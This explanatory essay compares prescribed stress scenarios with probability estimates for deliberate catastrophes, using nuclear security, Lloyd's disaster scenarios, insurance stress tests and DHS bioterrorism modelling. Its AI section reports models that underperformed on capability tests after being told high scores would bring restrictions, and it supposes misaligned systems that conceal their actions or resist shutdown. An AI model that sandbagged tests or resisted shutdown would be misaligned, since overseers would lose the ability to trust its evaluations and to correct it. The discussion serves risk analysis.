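# Prescribed stress scenarios and probability estimates for deliberate catastrophes and AI risk

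## Two ways to prepare for a catastrophe that someone intends

Governments, insurers and banks have two ways to prepare for disasters that have happened rarely or never. They can estimate how often losses of each size will occur, or they can assume that a single severe event has happened, work out its consequences, and check whether they would survive it. Both methods are used for storms and earthquakes, and also for adversarial catastrophes, in which an agent chooses its actions and can adapt to defences. A terrorist bombing is an example, as would be a cyberattack or a biological weapon that someone builds with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). The frequency of such an attack is usually much harder to estimate than the damage it would do, so it is important to distinguish the decisions that need a probability from those that can be made using a severe scenario alone.

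A prescribed scenario is a severe event that somebody specifies in advance, such as an explosion of a given size at a given address. A stress test is a calculation or exercise that checks whether an organisation would withstand it. A probabilistic model starts from a list of possible events, often thousands, gives each one a frequency and a loss, and combines them into a distribution. Disaster planners call the prescribed-scenario approach deterministic. *Deterministic and probabilistic risk*, a page on the UN disaster risk office's website PreventionWeb, compares it to asking whether a hospital can cope with a major earthquake.

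### Scenario, likelihood, consequence

The usual definition of risk comes from nuclear engineering. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a list of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage, and the risk is the whole list. Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability *and* consequence" to the popular formula "probability times consequence", because multiplying makes a rare ruinous event look the same as a frequent minor one.

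In a footnote they also defined a hazard as the same list without the likelihoods, leaving only pairs of scenario and damage. This is very nearly a prescribed scenario, since the two methods both specify a scenario and its damage and differ over whether to include its likelihood.

The entries in the third column depend on what one means by probability. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. To give probability a scale, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower, and you can use the same number for a horse race that will happen only once. They held that probability is meant for cases where data are missing, in reply to people who complain that there is too little data to use it.

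This view is correct, and it allows anyone to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, but it doesn't make the estimates agree. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must reach the same figure, but experts on rare disasters seldom have identical evidence, let alone identical background assumptions.

### A worked example

Suppose an organisation faces only three possible events. The unit of loss can be millions of dollars or anything else.

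| Event | Annual rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Yearly chance of a loss this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 50 | 100 | 2 | 2.6% |
| B | 1 in 200 | 400 | 2 | 0.6% |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

The fourth column adds up to 5, the average annual loss. An insurer that charged 5 a year would break even over a very long run, before expenses, although it would pay no claims in about 97 years out of 100. A and B each contribute 2 to the average, but an organisation with reserves of 150 would survive A but not B. Kaplan and Garrick's complaint is that the average hides this kind of difference.

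The last column holds the exceedance probability, the chance that losses in a year reach or pass a given amount. Each entry is the sum of the rates from the bottom row up to that row. Only C reaches 1,000, so that chance is 0.1%. Both B and C reach 400, so that chance is 0.5% plus 0.1%, or 0.6%. These sums slightly overstate the chances at these rates, because two events can happen in the same year. Catastrophe modellers therefore draw separate curves for the largest single event in a year and for the year's total. A and B together would cost 500, and the chance of both in one year is about 1 in 10,000.

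A return period is 1 divided by an exceedance probability. A loss of 400 or more has a return period of 1 divided by 0.006, or about 167 years. This is shorter than the 200 years implied by event B's rate of 1 in 200, because event C also causes a loss above 400. Return periods describe amounts of loss, not events. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling* (2013), a guide for people in the London insurance market who do not build models, states that there is no such thing as an "n-year event". For example, a rare Category 5 hurricane that skims the coast can cause a smaller loss than a more common Category 3 that moves inland.

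A return period expresses a yearly probability, so a 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of happening every year, including the year after it last happened. PreventionWeb puts the chance that a bridge will face a 1-in-100-year flood during its 50-year life at almost 2 in 5.

Suppose two experts disagree about the rate of B. One puts it at 1 in 2,000, a tenth of the figure in the table, and the other at 1 in 20, ten times that figure. The average annual loss is 3.2 on the first estimate and 23 on the second. The return period for a loss of 400 or more is about 670 years on the first and about 20 on the second. If a regulator told the organisation to hold enough money for a 1-in-200-year loss, it would need 100 on the first estimate and 400 on the second.

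One can average the experts' estimates. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk puts a probability distribution over each frequency, so the result includes the experts' disagreement. Weighting the three rates equally gives an average annual loss of 10.4, more than double the original figure. Most of that loss comes from the highest estimate, but the average alone doesn't show this.

The loss if B happens stays at 400 throughout. An organisation with 300 in reserve would fail and one with 450 would survive, whichever expert is right. The 400 is also an estimate, and people may dispute it, but they can settle much of that dispute by inspecting buildings, counting staff and reading contracts.

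### What each method leaves out

The US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) applies both methods to deliberate attacks. The Treasury runs this federal programme, which shares the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers. The report starts from the premise that past terrorism losses are too few to predict future ones in the ordinary way.

So officials wrote a scenario of a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and asked insurers what their existing policies would pay. The answers add up to about $14.6 billion, most of it for cyber losses. The federal government would at first pay about $4.8 billion of that total. The Treasury attached no probability to the attack and did not need one to see who would pay. It learned that the larger domestic insurers would draw about $1.1 billion in federal money, whereas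 they would have drawn none in the previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey.

The same report also uses a probabilistic model, with one run of 10,000 simulations covering a self-spreading ransomware worm and the cyber policies of 61 insurers. The average annual loss was $238.9 million. The loss was zero at the 50-year return period, $3.29 billion at 100 years and $49.21 billion at 1,000 years. Unlike the Ashburn figures, these can help an insurer set a premium or decide how much reinsurance to buy, but their accuracy depends on the simulated frequencies. If such worms were ten times rarer than the model assumes, the loss at the 100-year return period would instead have a return period of roughly 1,000 years.

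A scenario gives no frequency and covers only one event. An insurer that could pay for Ashburn still knows little about a different attack elsewhere. GFDRR's *Impact and risk*, a technical guide to disaster modelling, similarly notes that a single scenario cannot represent the range of outcomes around it. Somebody also has to choose the event. People may dismiss a worst case as unrealistic, but choosing the most likely case leaves out the rare catastrophes. PreventionWeb observes that it is hard to judge how much money a scenario deserves without some idea of how probable it is. For some decisions, though, it may be enough to know that the probability is above a break-even point.

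A probabilistic model needs either data or defensible judgments, and it too covers only the events on its list. Adding events to the list does not reveal the worst case. The Lloyd's Market Association warns that models are weakest in the extreme tail, and that "total loss" is the only sensible answer to a question about the worst possible loss.

Kaplan and Garrick knew the objection about missing events because critics had raised it against a well-known study of reactor accidents. They proposed an extra category, "other", for every scenario nobody had thought of. An analyst can estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The evidence here is that nothing in that category has happened in all the years of operation so far. This argument is reasonable for a fleet of similar turbines, but it depends on the coming years being like the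 past ones.

Many institutions combine the two methods. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each national risk and assigns it to one of five likelihood bands. This scenario is the worst plausible version of the risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only the next two for malicious risks, because those threats can change much faster.

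### Why intent matters

Kaplan and Garrick tell of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox by people who meant him harm. If anyone had asked him beforehand whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said of course not. They used the story to show that risk depends on what the observer knows, but it is an equally good argument against relying on past frequencies. However many times the man had safely collected his mail, he could not have used that count to predict what would happen on the day someone decided to hurt him.

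The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) argues that the probability of terrorist attacks is harder to estimate than that of natural hazards, which usually have long records and partly understood physics. Historical data on terrorism will rarely support statistically valid estimates of how often attacks occur, and the probabilities change as defenders act, because an intelligent adversary looks for targets that are both weak and valuable.

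Data can be scarce for natural disasters as well as for attacks. The council's own example is the Sacramento–San Joaquin delta in California, where an earthquake could breach the old levees, let in salt water and interrupt a large part of the water supply to Los Angeles for as long as nine months. That has never happened, and the risk is about as hard to analyze as terrorism. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker may respond to stronger defenses at one target by choosing another, and analysts disagree about whether fixed probabilities can represent such an opponent at all.

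Scenarios also have a weakness here. An attacker can avoid the event that the defenders rehearsed, so the calculation of that event's damage, though still correct, may not apply to the attack that occurs.

### AI misuse and loss of control

Two kinds of AI catastrophe raise these problems to different degrees. AI misuse is when people use an AI system to cause serious harm. Loss of control is when an AI system acts outside human control in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control slightly more narrowly, as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report places the two in separate categories, malicious use and malfunctions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises malicious use as requiring someone who intends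 harm, and a malfunction as a system failing or operating outside its intended limits.

Misuse of AI is like any other attack in that a person has a motive, picks a target and reacts to defences. AI changes how many people can attack. The UK government notes that AI can automate cyberattacks and lower the barrier to entry. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for an earlier edition of the register has officials judge the likelihood of malicious risks by weighing attackers' intent against their capability. A new AI model can suddenly raise capability without changing intent. Past frequencies then mislead because attackers make choices and because more people are able to attack.

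Loss of control only partly resembles an attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would require a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A person could supply the propensity by building or instructing a system to escape control, but a system can also become misaligned through training, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This was an unintended defect, the kind of problem that accident analysis normally covers.

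A capable misaligned system comes to resemble an attacker later, if it conceals what it does or resists shutdown. Its behaviour then depends on the defences, as a terrorist's does. In experiments, some models have shown a mild form of this by scoring below their usual level on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety when a system can change its behaviour in response to the test.

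In other respects, defenders are better placed against AI than against terrorists. Developers can run the same model thousands of times under varied conditions, and the people who deploy it decide what it may access. But they have no record of catastrophic losses of control from which to estimate a frequency. Expert opinion does not fill this gap, because some experts consider such scenarios implausible while others consider even human extinction plausible.

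A prescribed scenario partly avoids that dispute. A company can test whether it could shut down a misbehaving system within an hour without first agreeing on how likely the misbehaviour is. But any stress test for loss of control has to begin while people can still do something about it, because testing whether a company would withstand extinction isn't useful.

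## Before 2001: prescribed attackers at nuclear plants and prescribed disasters at Lloyd's

In the 1970s US nuclear regulators calculated the odds of a reactor accident. For attacks, they described a hypothetical enemy and required every plant to be able to fight it off, without calculating the odds of an attack. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has used disaster scenarios since 1995 and now also runs a probabilistic model.

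### Odds for accidents but not for sabotage

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. Kaplan and Garrick used their "other" category to answer this study's critics.

Commercial reactors had not yet had an accident that seriously harmed the public, so Rasmussen's team calculated the probability of one from the failures of ordinary parts, which happen often enough to measure. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree works backward from the failure of a safety system to the pumps, valves and operator mistakes that could cause it.

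As an invented example, suppose a pipe bursts once in 10,000 years and emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100 when needed. The chance of both in a given year is 1 in a million. The team combined a great many chains of failures like this for two real plants and put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is about 1 in 200 each year.

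The study did not estimate the probability of sabotage. It judged only that saboteurs were unlikely to cause more damage than the worst accidents it had already analysed. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis criticised the study for greatly understating its uncertainties, but agreed with leaving sabotage out because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence.

The multiplication in the pipe example also stops working when someone intends the result, because it treats the cooling failure as independent of the pipe break. Analysts can correct for a shared cause, such as an earthquake that breaks the pipe and the backup pumps together. But saboteurs would disable the backup on purpose, so the chance of losing both is the chance that somebody tries and succeeds, and records of pump failures don't help analysts estimate that.

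### The attacker a plant must repel

The NRC's alternative was the design basis threat. The name comes from engineering, where a "design basis" earthquake is the one a plant's designers must allow for. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines the threat as the characteristics, equipment, attack mechanisms and tactics of an adversary that plants must be able to defend against. For power plants, the attackers' aim is radiological sabotage, meaning damage that could release radiation. Two factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also be able to prevent its theft.

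The version from the late 1970s described several well-trained attackers with automatic weapons and as many explosives as they could carry, possibly with help from an employee. The public rule doesn't give the exact number of attackers or list all their weapons, since a real attacker could use those details to plan a slightly larger assault.

A plant's owner therefore does not have to estimate how likely an attack is. The NRC roughly judges likelihood when it decides which attackers to include, using intelligence about what terrorists have done and can do. It also considers what private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat, and it leaves attacks by foreign states to the government, so the design basis threat is much less severe than the worst attack imaginable.

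This judgment can go out of date. In February 1993 an intruder drove a car through the gates of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and later that month terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the threat in 1994. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, argues that the requirements were still too weak in 2001. According to the group's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, al Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York on 11 September but decided against it, partly because it wrongly believed the airspace was protected. The NRC later enlarged the assumed attacking force.

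Al Qaeda's choice shows that a defence that does not exist can deter an attack. A plant's ability to repel the prescribed attackers is also a poor guide to the chance of an attack, because the people planning one may know nothing about the guards.

### Mock attacks

Before 2001 the NRC tested each plant with a mock attack about once every eight years, as the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2003. The NRC introduced a redesigned programme in November 2004 and now tests each plant every three years.

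Each inspection has two phases. In the first, inspectors walk round the site, count the defenders and study their positions. They run tabletop drills on a model of the plant, then design attacks on its weak points with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. In the second phase, a mock adversary force carries out the attacks, with electronic equipment in place of live weapons. It tries to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the spent fuel pool. One group of guards takes part in the exercise while another continues to protect the plant.

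In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises during 18 inspections, one of them at a uranium factory. It rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective, and it cancelled three more because of bad weather and a government shutdown. A marginal rating means the guards lost part of the target set, but not all of it, before they stopped the attackers. An ineffective rating means the site did not show it could carry out its protective strategy. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, never more than two in a year, and gave all the resulting inspection findings its lowest level of significance.

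A success rate of 30 out of 33 does not mean that a real attack would fail nine times out of ten. The guards know that an exercise is coming, which makes their job easier, but the mock attackers get an official tour and a team of inspectors to find weak points, which real attackers would probably lack. There is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger. The exercises are more useful for finding faults that the owner can fix, and the NRC requires temporary protection where necessary while the owner makes longer-term repairs.

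After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to stop conducting its own exercises and instead observe a single exercise that the plant's owner conducts. This should be cheaper, and the NRC wants owners to find their own weaknesses. But an owner has less reason than an inspector to design an attack that its guards might lose to, so a good result would be weaker evidence of good security than it is now.

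### Why Lloyd's prescribes disasters

Lloyd's is a marketplace in which groups of investors, known as syndicates, insure large or unusual risks. Between 1988 and 1992 the market lost about £8 billion, partly on old asbestos claims and partly on disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion. Many syndicates had also sold one another insurance against large claims, known as reinsurance. The cost of a single disaster could therefore pass round the market several times, and some syndicates owed far more than they had expected.

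Lloyd's introduced its Realistic Disaster Scenarios in 1995. An insurer with thousands of policies may not notice how many of them a single event would trigger, and a scenario requires it to count them. Lloyd's says in *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* that experience shows the market must be able to withstand several catastrophes in one year. It uses the scenarios to test individual syndicates and the market as a whole.

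Every syndicate must report its estimated losses from the compulsory scenarios, and Lloyd's tracks the total. Nine of the eleven headings on the compulsory list are natural disasters, including a Florida windstorm, a Californian earthquake and a British flood. The other two are terrorism and cyber risks.

Lloyd's also has more specialised scenarios for marine accidents, the loss of a major industrial complex, aircraft collisions, satellites, liability claims and political risks. A syndicate reports these only if its loss would pass a threshold. Lloyd's *2026 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for the aircraft collision at a loss before reinsurance of 10% of the syndicate's capital plus expected profit, or a loss after reinsurance of 3%. The syndicate must assume that two airliners collide over a major city and that they belong to the two airlines for which it has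 provided the most cover. For 2026, Lloyd's removed its caps on the liability claims in this scenario and asked syndicates to state and explain their own assumptions.

Finally, each syndicate must invent two scenarios, Alternatives A and B, which should be the largest realistic accumulations of losses that the other scenarios miss. For 2027, Lloyd's has also started asking each syndicate for a separate description of its choices.

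Lloyd's can add scenarios when a new threat appears. Insurance Times reported on one such scenario from the 2000s, in which terrorists attack up to five airports and damage 15 passenger planes. Rolf Tolle, then a senior Lloyd's official, said recent events had highlighted terrorists' continuing interest in aviation.

### A two-tonne bomb in Manhattan

The Lloyd's specification for 2026 includes a two-tonne bomb in Manhattan that kills 1,000 people. Syndicates must assume that the bomb destroys everything they insure within 200 metres, causes 25% damage between 200 and 400 metres, and causes 10% damage between 400 and 500 metres. A syndicate can calculate its property loss from the locations of the properties it insures.

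Suppose it insures property worth $200 million in the inner zone, $400 million in the middle and $500 million in the outer one.

| Distance from the bomb | Insured value | Assumed damage | Loss with full cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | $200m | 100% | $200m |
| 200 to 400 m | $400m | 25% | $100m |
| 400 to 500 m | $500m | 10% | $50m |
| Total | $1,100m | | $350m |

Some property policies exclude terrorism but still pay for a fire that follows an attack, as several US states, including New York, require. If all the policies in the example were of this kind, the loss would be $35 million, a tenth as much. Life, accident and employers' policies would pay additional claims for the 1,000 deaths.

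Lloyd's sets two guideline limits on these losses in *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026). The gross loss, before reinsurance, should not exceed 80% of the syndicate's capital plus expected profit. The final net loss, after reinsurers have paid, should not exceed 30% of that sum. If the example syndicate's capital plus expected profit total $500 million, its limits are $400 million gross and $150 million net. The full-cover loss of $350 million is within the gross limit, but reinsurers would have to pay at least $200 million of it to meet the net limit. The fire-only loss of $35 million is within both limits without reinsurance.

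These limits discourage a syndicate from insuring too much in one place. Each extra dollar of cover beside the bomb adds a dollar to the scenario loss, while a dollar of cover 450 metres away adds ten cents. Cover beyond 500 metres adds nothing, so a syndicate could report a small loss and still have a dangerous concentration a few streets away. Alternatives A and B are meant to detect such concentrations, but the limits apply to those two scenarios only if the syndicate uses the standard model that Lloyd's provides rather than its own internal model.

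The four cyber scenarios are harder to draw on a map, because the same software or supplier can connect customers on different continents. Recent specifications have included an attack that blacks out part of the US power grid, the failure of a large cloud-computing provider, and ransomware that spreads between companies. A syndicate must work out which customers would lose electricity or computing, for how long, and which policies would pay. Unlike the bomb scenario, the cyber scenarios include some wording about return periods.

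### What Lloyd's uses probabilities for

The scenario specification includes a caveat that it tests losses "without commenting on their likelihood". Without a likelihood, the Manhattan loss can't be used to work out how much capital a syndicate needs for all its risks together. For natural disasters, Lloyd's approaches that question with the Lloyd's Catastrophe Model, which combines the outputs of the syndicates' own models.

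Syndicates submit tables of simulated losses, divided by region, type of disaster and class of insurance. Lloyd's feeds the combined results into its internal model for calculating the whole market's capital, and also uses them to decide how much catastrophe risk the market should carry. It compares a syndicate's figures in this return with those in its separate capital return, and asks the syndicate to explain any material difference.

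The annual business forecast uses both methods. For natural disasters, syndicates forecast the total yearly loss that has a 1-in-30 chance of being exceeded, with separate figures for the whole world, US windstorms and North American earthquakes. For terrorism, cyberattacks, marine accidents, aircraft collisions and liability claims, they estimate the losses from specific scenarios.

Syndicates must still estimate some probabilities for terrorism and cyberattacks, because the capital return requires an average loss and a 1-in-200-year loss for non-natural catastrophes too. Lloyd's expects the scenario forecasts to be consistent with any scenarios a syndicate used to estimate those losses. The Manhattan loss may therefore help to determine the capital figure, but only after someone has estimated how often such a bombing would occur.

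Probabilities also affect the scenario limits, because Lloyd's derives a syndicate's capital requirement from a 1-in-200-year loss and then adds a margin. If the syndicate in the example revised its model and the requirement rose by $100 million, its gross scenario limit would rise by $80 million, even though the estimate of damage from the bomb would be unchanged.

Lloyd's has two further checks on probabilistic loss estimates. To limit how quickly losses grow in the extreme tail, it requires syndicates with their own models to keep the 1-in-500-year loss after reinsurance to no more than 135% of the 1-in-200-year loss. It also asks syndicates to recalculate their position with natural catastrophe losses higher than the models predict, including a 25% increase for their most important region and peril other than US windstorms.

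Lloyd's uses a simpler measure for war and for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Syndicates generally need its permission before insuring these risks, and must report how much they expect to cover in each specified country or region. This measure doesn't require an estimated frequency or a detailed scenario, but it gives only a rough idea of the loss.

### The live insurance exercise of 2026

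Lloyd's syndicates receive their scenarios well before they have to report, and the British regulator used to work the same way. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, published 11 scenarios in the summer of 2015 and gave insurers until October to reply. In one of them, according to Insurance Journal (2015), two-ton bombs exploded simultaneously near the Lloyd's building, outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, and in a third city. This kind of test checks an insurer's accounts, but not whether its managers could find out what it owed during the crisis.

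The PRA designed its Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test (DyGIST) to do that. The Bank of England describes the exercise as a simulation of how firms respond to a sequence of adverse events in real time. Its *Update on the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2024) postponed the exercise to May 2026 to reduce the burden on insurers while they prepared for new reporting rules. The PRA then invited 25 insurers, including the Society of Lloyd's, that together wrote more than 80% of the premiums in the market it regulates. The Bank of England's *Update on 2026 DyGIST* lists them and warns that participants would not see the final scenarios until the live phase.

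The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) said that the PRA treated the exercise as a live "fire drill" rather than a check on models. Over three weeks the regulator released news of a global market downturn, several natural disasters and a ransomware attack on manufacturers, which was the only deliberate event. Insurers had to revise their loss estimates and decide what to do as each piece of news arrived.

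The PRA published its findings on 23 November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026), no insurer fell below its Solvency Capital Requirement, the amount of capital that regulations require. The market downturn reduced the insurers' capital the most, from 183% of the requirement to 158%. Reinsurance cut the losses from the insured disasters by about 72%.

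The figure may overstate how secure that protection is. No single reinsurer bore more than 10% of the participants' gross losses from any one event, but some insurers shared their reinsurance with other companies in the same group, and it was unclear how much each could claim if several suffered losses at once. Insurers also planned to ask their parent companies for money, but the exercise didn't test whether the parents would have any to spare in the same crisis.

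The ransomware results suggest that damage can be hard to estimate even when the attack is specified. Insurers' methods for estimating cyber losses varied considerably and relied heavily on professional judgment. Several insurers could not get enough detail about which technology and suppliers their customers depended on. This information is often incomplete for ransomware, whereas a bomb's blast zone can be matched to a list of addresses. Hughes (2026), in *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps*, also reported that the PRA had flagged weaknesses in cyber data.

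In September, before the results came out, *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026) reported that the industry objected to the live format's heavy reporting demands. The PRA has no plans for another general insurance stress test before 2029, but it expects insurers to consider running live exercises of their own.

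## After 2001: estimating the odds of deliberate attacks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government tried to estimate the probability of terrorist attacks, something nuclear regulators had not done for sabotage. It merged 22 federal agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and national laboratories proposed that the new department use probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for reactors. Brown and Cox (2011) recount this history in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* to argue that the method does not suit terrorism. According to the National Research Council, Rasmussen had warned in 1976 that the reactor study's assumption of random failures was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

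### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The department's basic formula was risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. Suppose terrorists have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking a bridge this year, would succeed half the time, and would then cause $200 million of damage. The risk is an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

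The formula works well for floods, and the National Research Council traces it to nineteenth-century forecasts for the Thames. River records give the threat, levee tests the vulnerability, and property surveys the consequence. The estimate can still be wrong by a factor of 3 to 10 or more, but the threat does not depend on the vulnerability, because a weak levee does not make heavy rain more likely.

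With terrorists, the three factors depend on one another. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticised methods that use the formula to decide which American infrastructure to protect. One of its objections is that correlations between the factors can reverse the ranking of targets. As an invented example, suppose a theatre holds 100 people half the time, when an attack would certainly succeed, and is empty the other half, when an attack would certainly fail. The formula multiplies an average vulnerability of 50% by an average consequence of 50 deaths, giving 25 deaths per attack. An office that always holds 60 people, and where an attack always has a 50% chance of success, ranks higher, with 30. But an attack on the theatre at a random time would kill 50 people on average, and terrorists who checked the performance times would kill 100.

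The National Research Council similarly concluded in its 2010 review of the department that threat, vulnerability and consequence are sensible headings for thinking about terrorism, but that multiplying them is not an adequate way to calculate the risk.

In practice the calculation was sometimes much cruder. FEMA, the department's disaster agency, awarded more than $7 billion in grants in 2008, and programmes covering over half of its grant money used some form of risk analysis. FEMA set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all. For most programmes it gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence a weight of 80%. Population dominated the consequence figure, so the formula allocated money largely by population. Distributing grants this way doesn't require estimating what terrorists will do, though it may be fair.

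### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The department's most ambitious attempt concerned biological weapons. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of the threat, and DHS completed the first in 2006. It covered the deliberate release of 28 biological agents, including anthrax. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (2008) explains how the assessment's model worked.

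It was an event tree, like those in the reactor study, with 17 stages in roughly the order of an attack. The first stage had four possible frequencies of attempted attacks. Terrorists then chose among eight kinds of target and 28 agents, which made 4 × 8 × 28 = 896 branches. Later stages covered obtaining, producing, moving and releasing the agent, with several points where the authorities might intervene. In principle the whole tree had about a billion paths, but many ended early because the plot failed, and the analysts ran each agent separately. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios.

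Each branch stood for a technical failure, a decision by the government or a decision by the terrorists. Groups of experts, mostly from the Battelle Memorial Institute, the contractor that built the model, gave an expected probability for each branch and some indication of how uncertain they were. A computer drew a value for every branch from the resulting ranges, worked through the tree, and repeated the process 500 times for each agent.

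Separate models estimated how many people would die at the end of each path, based on the amount of agent released, how well it dispersed, whether it spread between people, and how well doctors could respond. Once terrorists had chosen an agent, a typical scenario might have a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and kill tens of thousands of people. A scenario that killed 50,000 would add five millionths of a death to the expected total.

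The main product was a chart ranking the 28 agents by expected deaths, with a range around each average. DHS divided all the figures by the total across all agents, so the averages added up to 1. The chart therefore showed each agent's share of the risk but not how large the risk was.

### What the reviewers found

DHS itself had commissioned the review. One problem was an arithmetic error. The model allowed terrorists who succeeded once to attack again. If each further attack has a 90% chance of success, the expected number of attacks before one fails is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10. The formula in the assessment gave 1.25. When the reviewers pointed out the mistake, Battelle produced a new formula that gave 91. The model multiplied deaths by this number, so either error could distort the results badly.

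The ranges around the experts' probabilities were unnecessary. If experts think a branch is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 30%, the overall distribution of deaths is the same as if they had said 20%. The ranges could have shown how much the experts' uncertainty mattered, but the reviewers found no analysis that made meaningful use of them.

Dividing by the total did more harm. If a cheap new detector cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, each agent's share would stay the same. The chart would not change, so it could not help an official decide whether to buy the detector.

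The most important criticism was that the model treated the probabilities of terrorists' choices as inputs. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the model would predict more deaths from it but would leave the chance of terrorists choosing it unchanged. The National Research Council concluded that the analysis should calculate these probabilities instead. It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults.

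The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a later chapter of the same review, offers alternatives. One keeps much of the event tree but has the terrorists choose whichever branch leads to the greatest expected damage. In another, the government invests in defences, terrorists observe them and choose the most damaging attack their resources allow, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. A computer searches for the investments that make the worst attack least harmful. The chapter also recommends red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. This can reveal attacks that officials have overlooked, but it doesn't directly show which defence to buy.

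The reviewers also wanted to delete the stage that estimated how often terrorists would attack. Deleting it would make the model simpler and easier to defend. Without an estimate of attack frequency, however, the model could compare two ways of spending a biodefence budget but could not show how large the budget should be.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* thanked the reviewers and promised to adopt advice that was credible and substantiated. The department also polled outside specialists, including John Garrick of Kaplan and Garrick, about event trees. By 2010 the department reported that it was acting on most of the recommendations, but the National Research Council called the changes incremental. The department still planned to represent terrorists with estimated probabilities, and the model was so complex that only Battelle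 could run it.

The health department, which had to prepare the country for a biological attack, declined to rely on either the 2006 or the 2008 assessment. Its staff had received a document without the software or the main data, so they could not test different assumptions. For instance, they wanted to group all the attacks whose victims would need help breathing, because the same preparations would work for several agents. A DHS representative replied that other users, including the Defense Department and the White House, were satisfied. The health officials' complaint seems stronger, since a ranking of agents does little to help someone choose equipment that works against many of them.

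### Attackers who react and attackers who know more

Brown and Cox go further than the reviewers and argue that an estimate can change the probability it is meant to measure. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the terrorists learn the ranking. They avoid the top two, which the defenders have probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look too difficult. They carry out the third instead, which makes the ranking wrong. Less confident terrorists might pick whichever attack the defenders think most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would come true.

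Secrecy would prevent both problems, but terrorists may also know things the defenders don't. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defenders can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. They expect the terrorists to choose B, so they concentrate on B, which saves 540,000 lives on average if they are right.

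Now suppose the terrorists can find out beforehand whether B will work. Six times in ten they learn that it will, and go ahead. The other four times they switch to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the defences saves 576,000. The experts gave the correct probabilities of success, but they erred in predicting the terrorists' choice from what the defenders knew.

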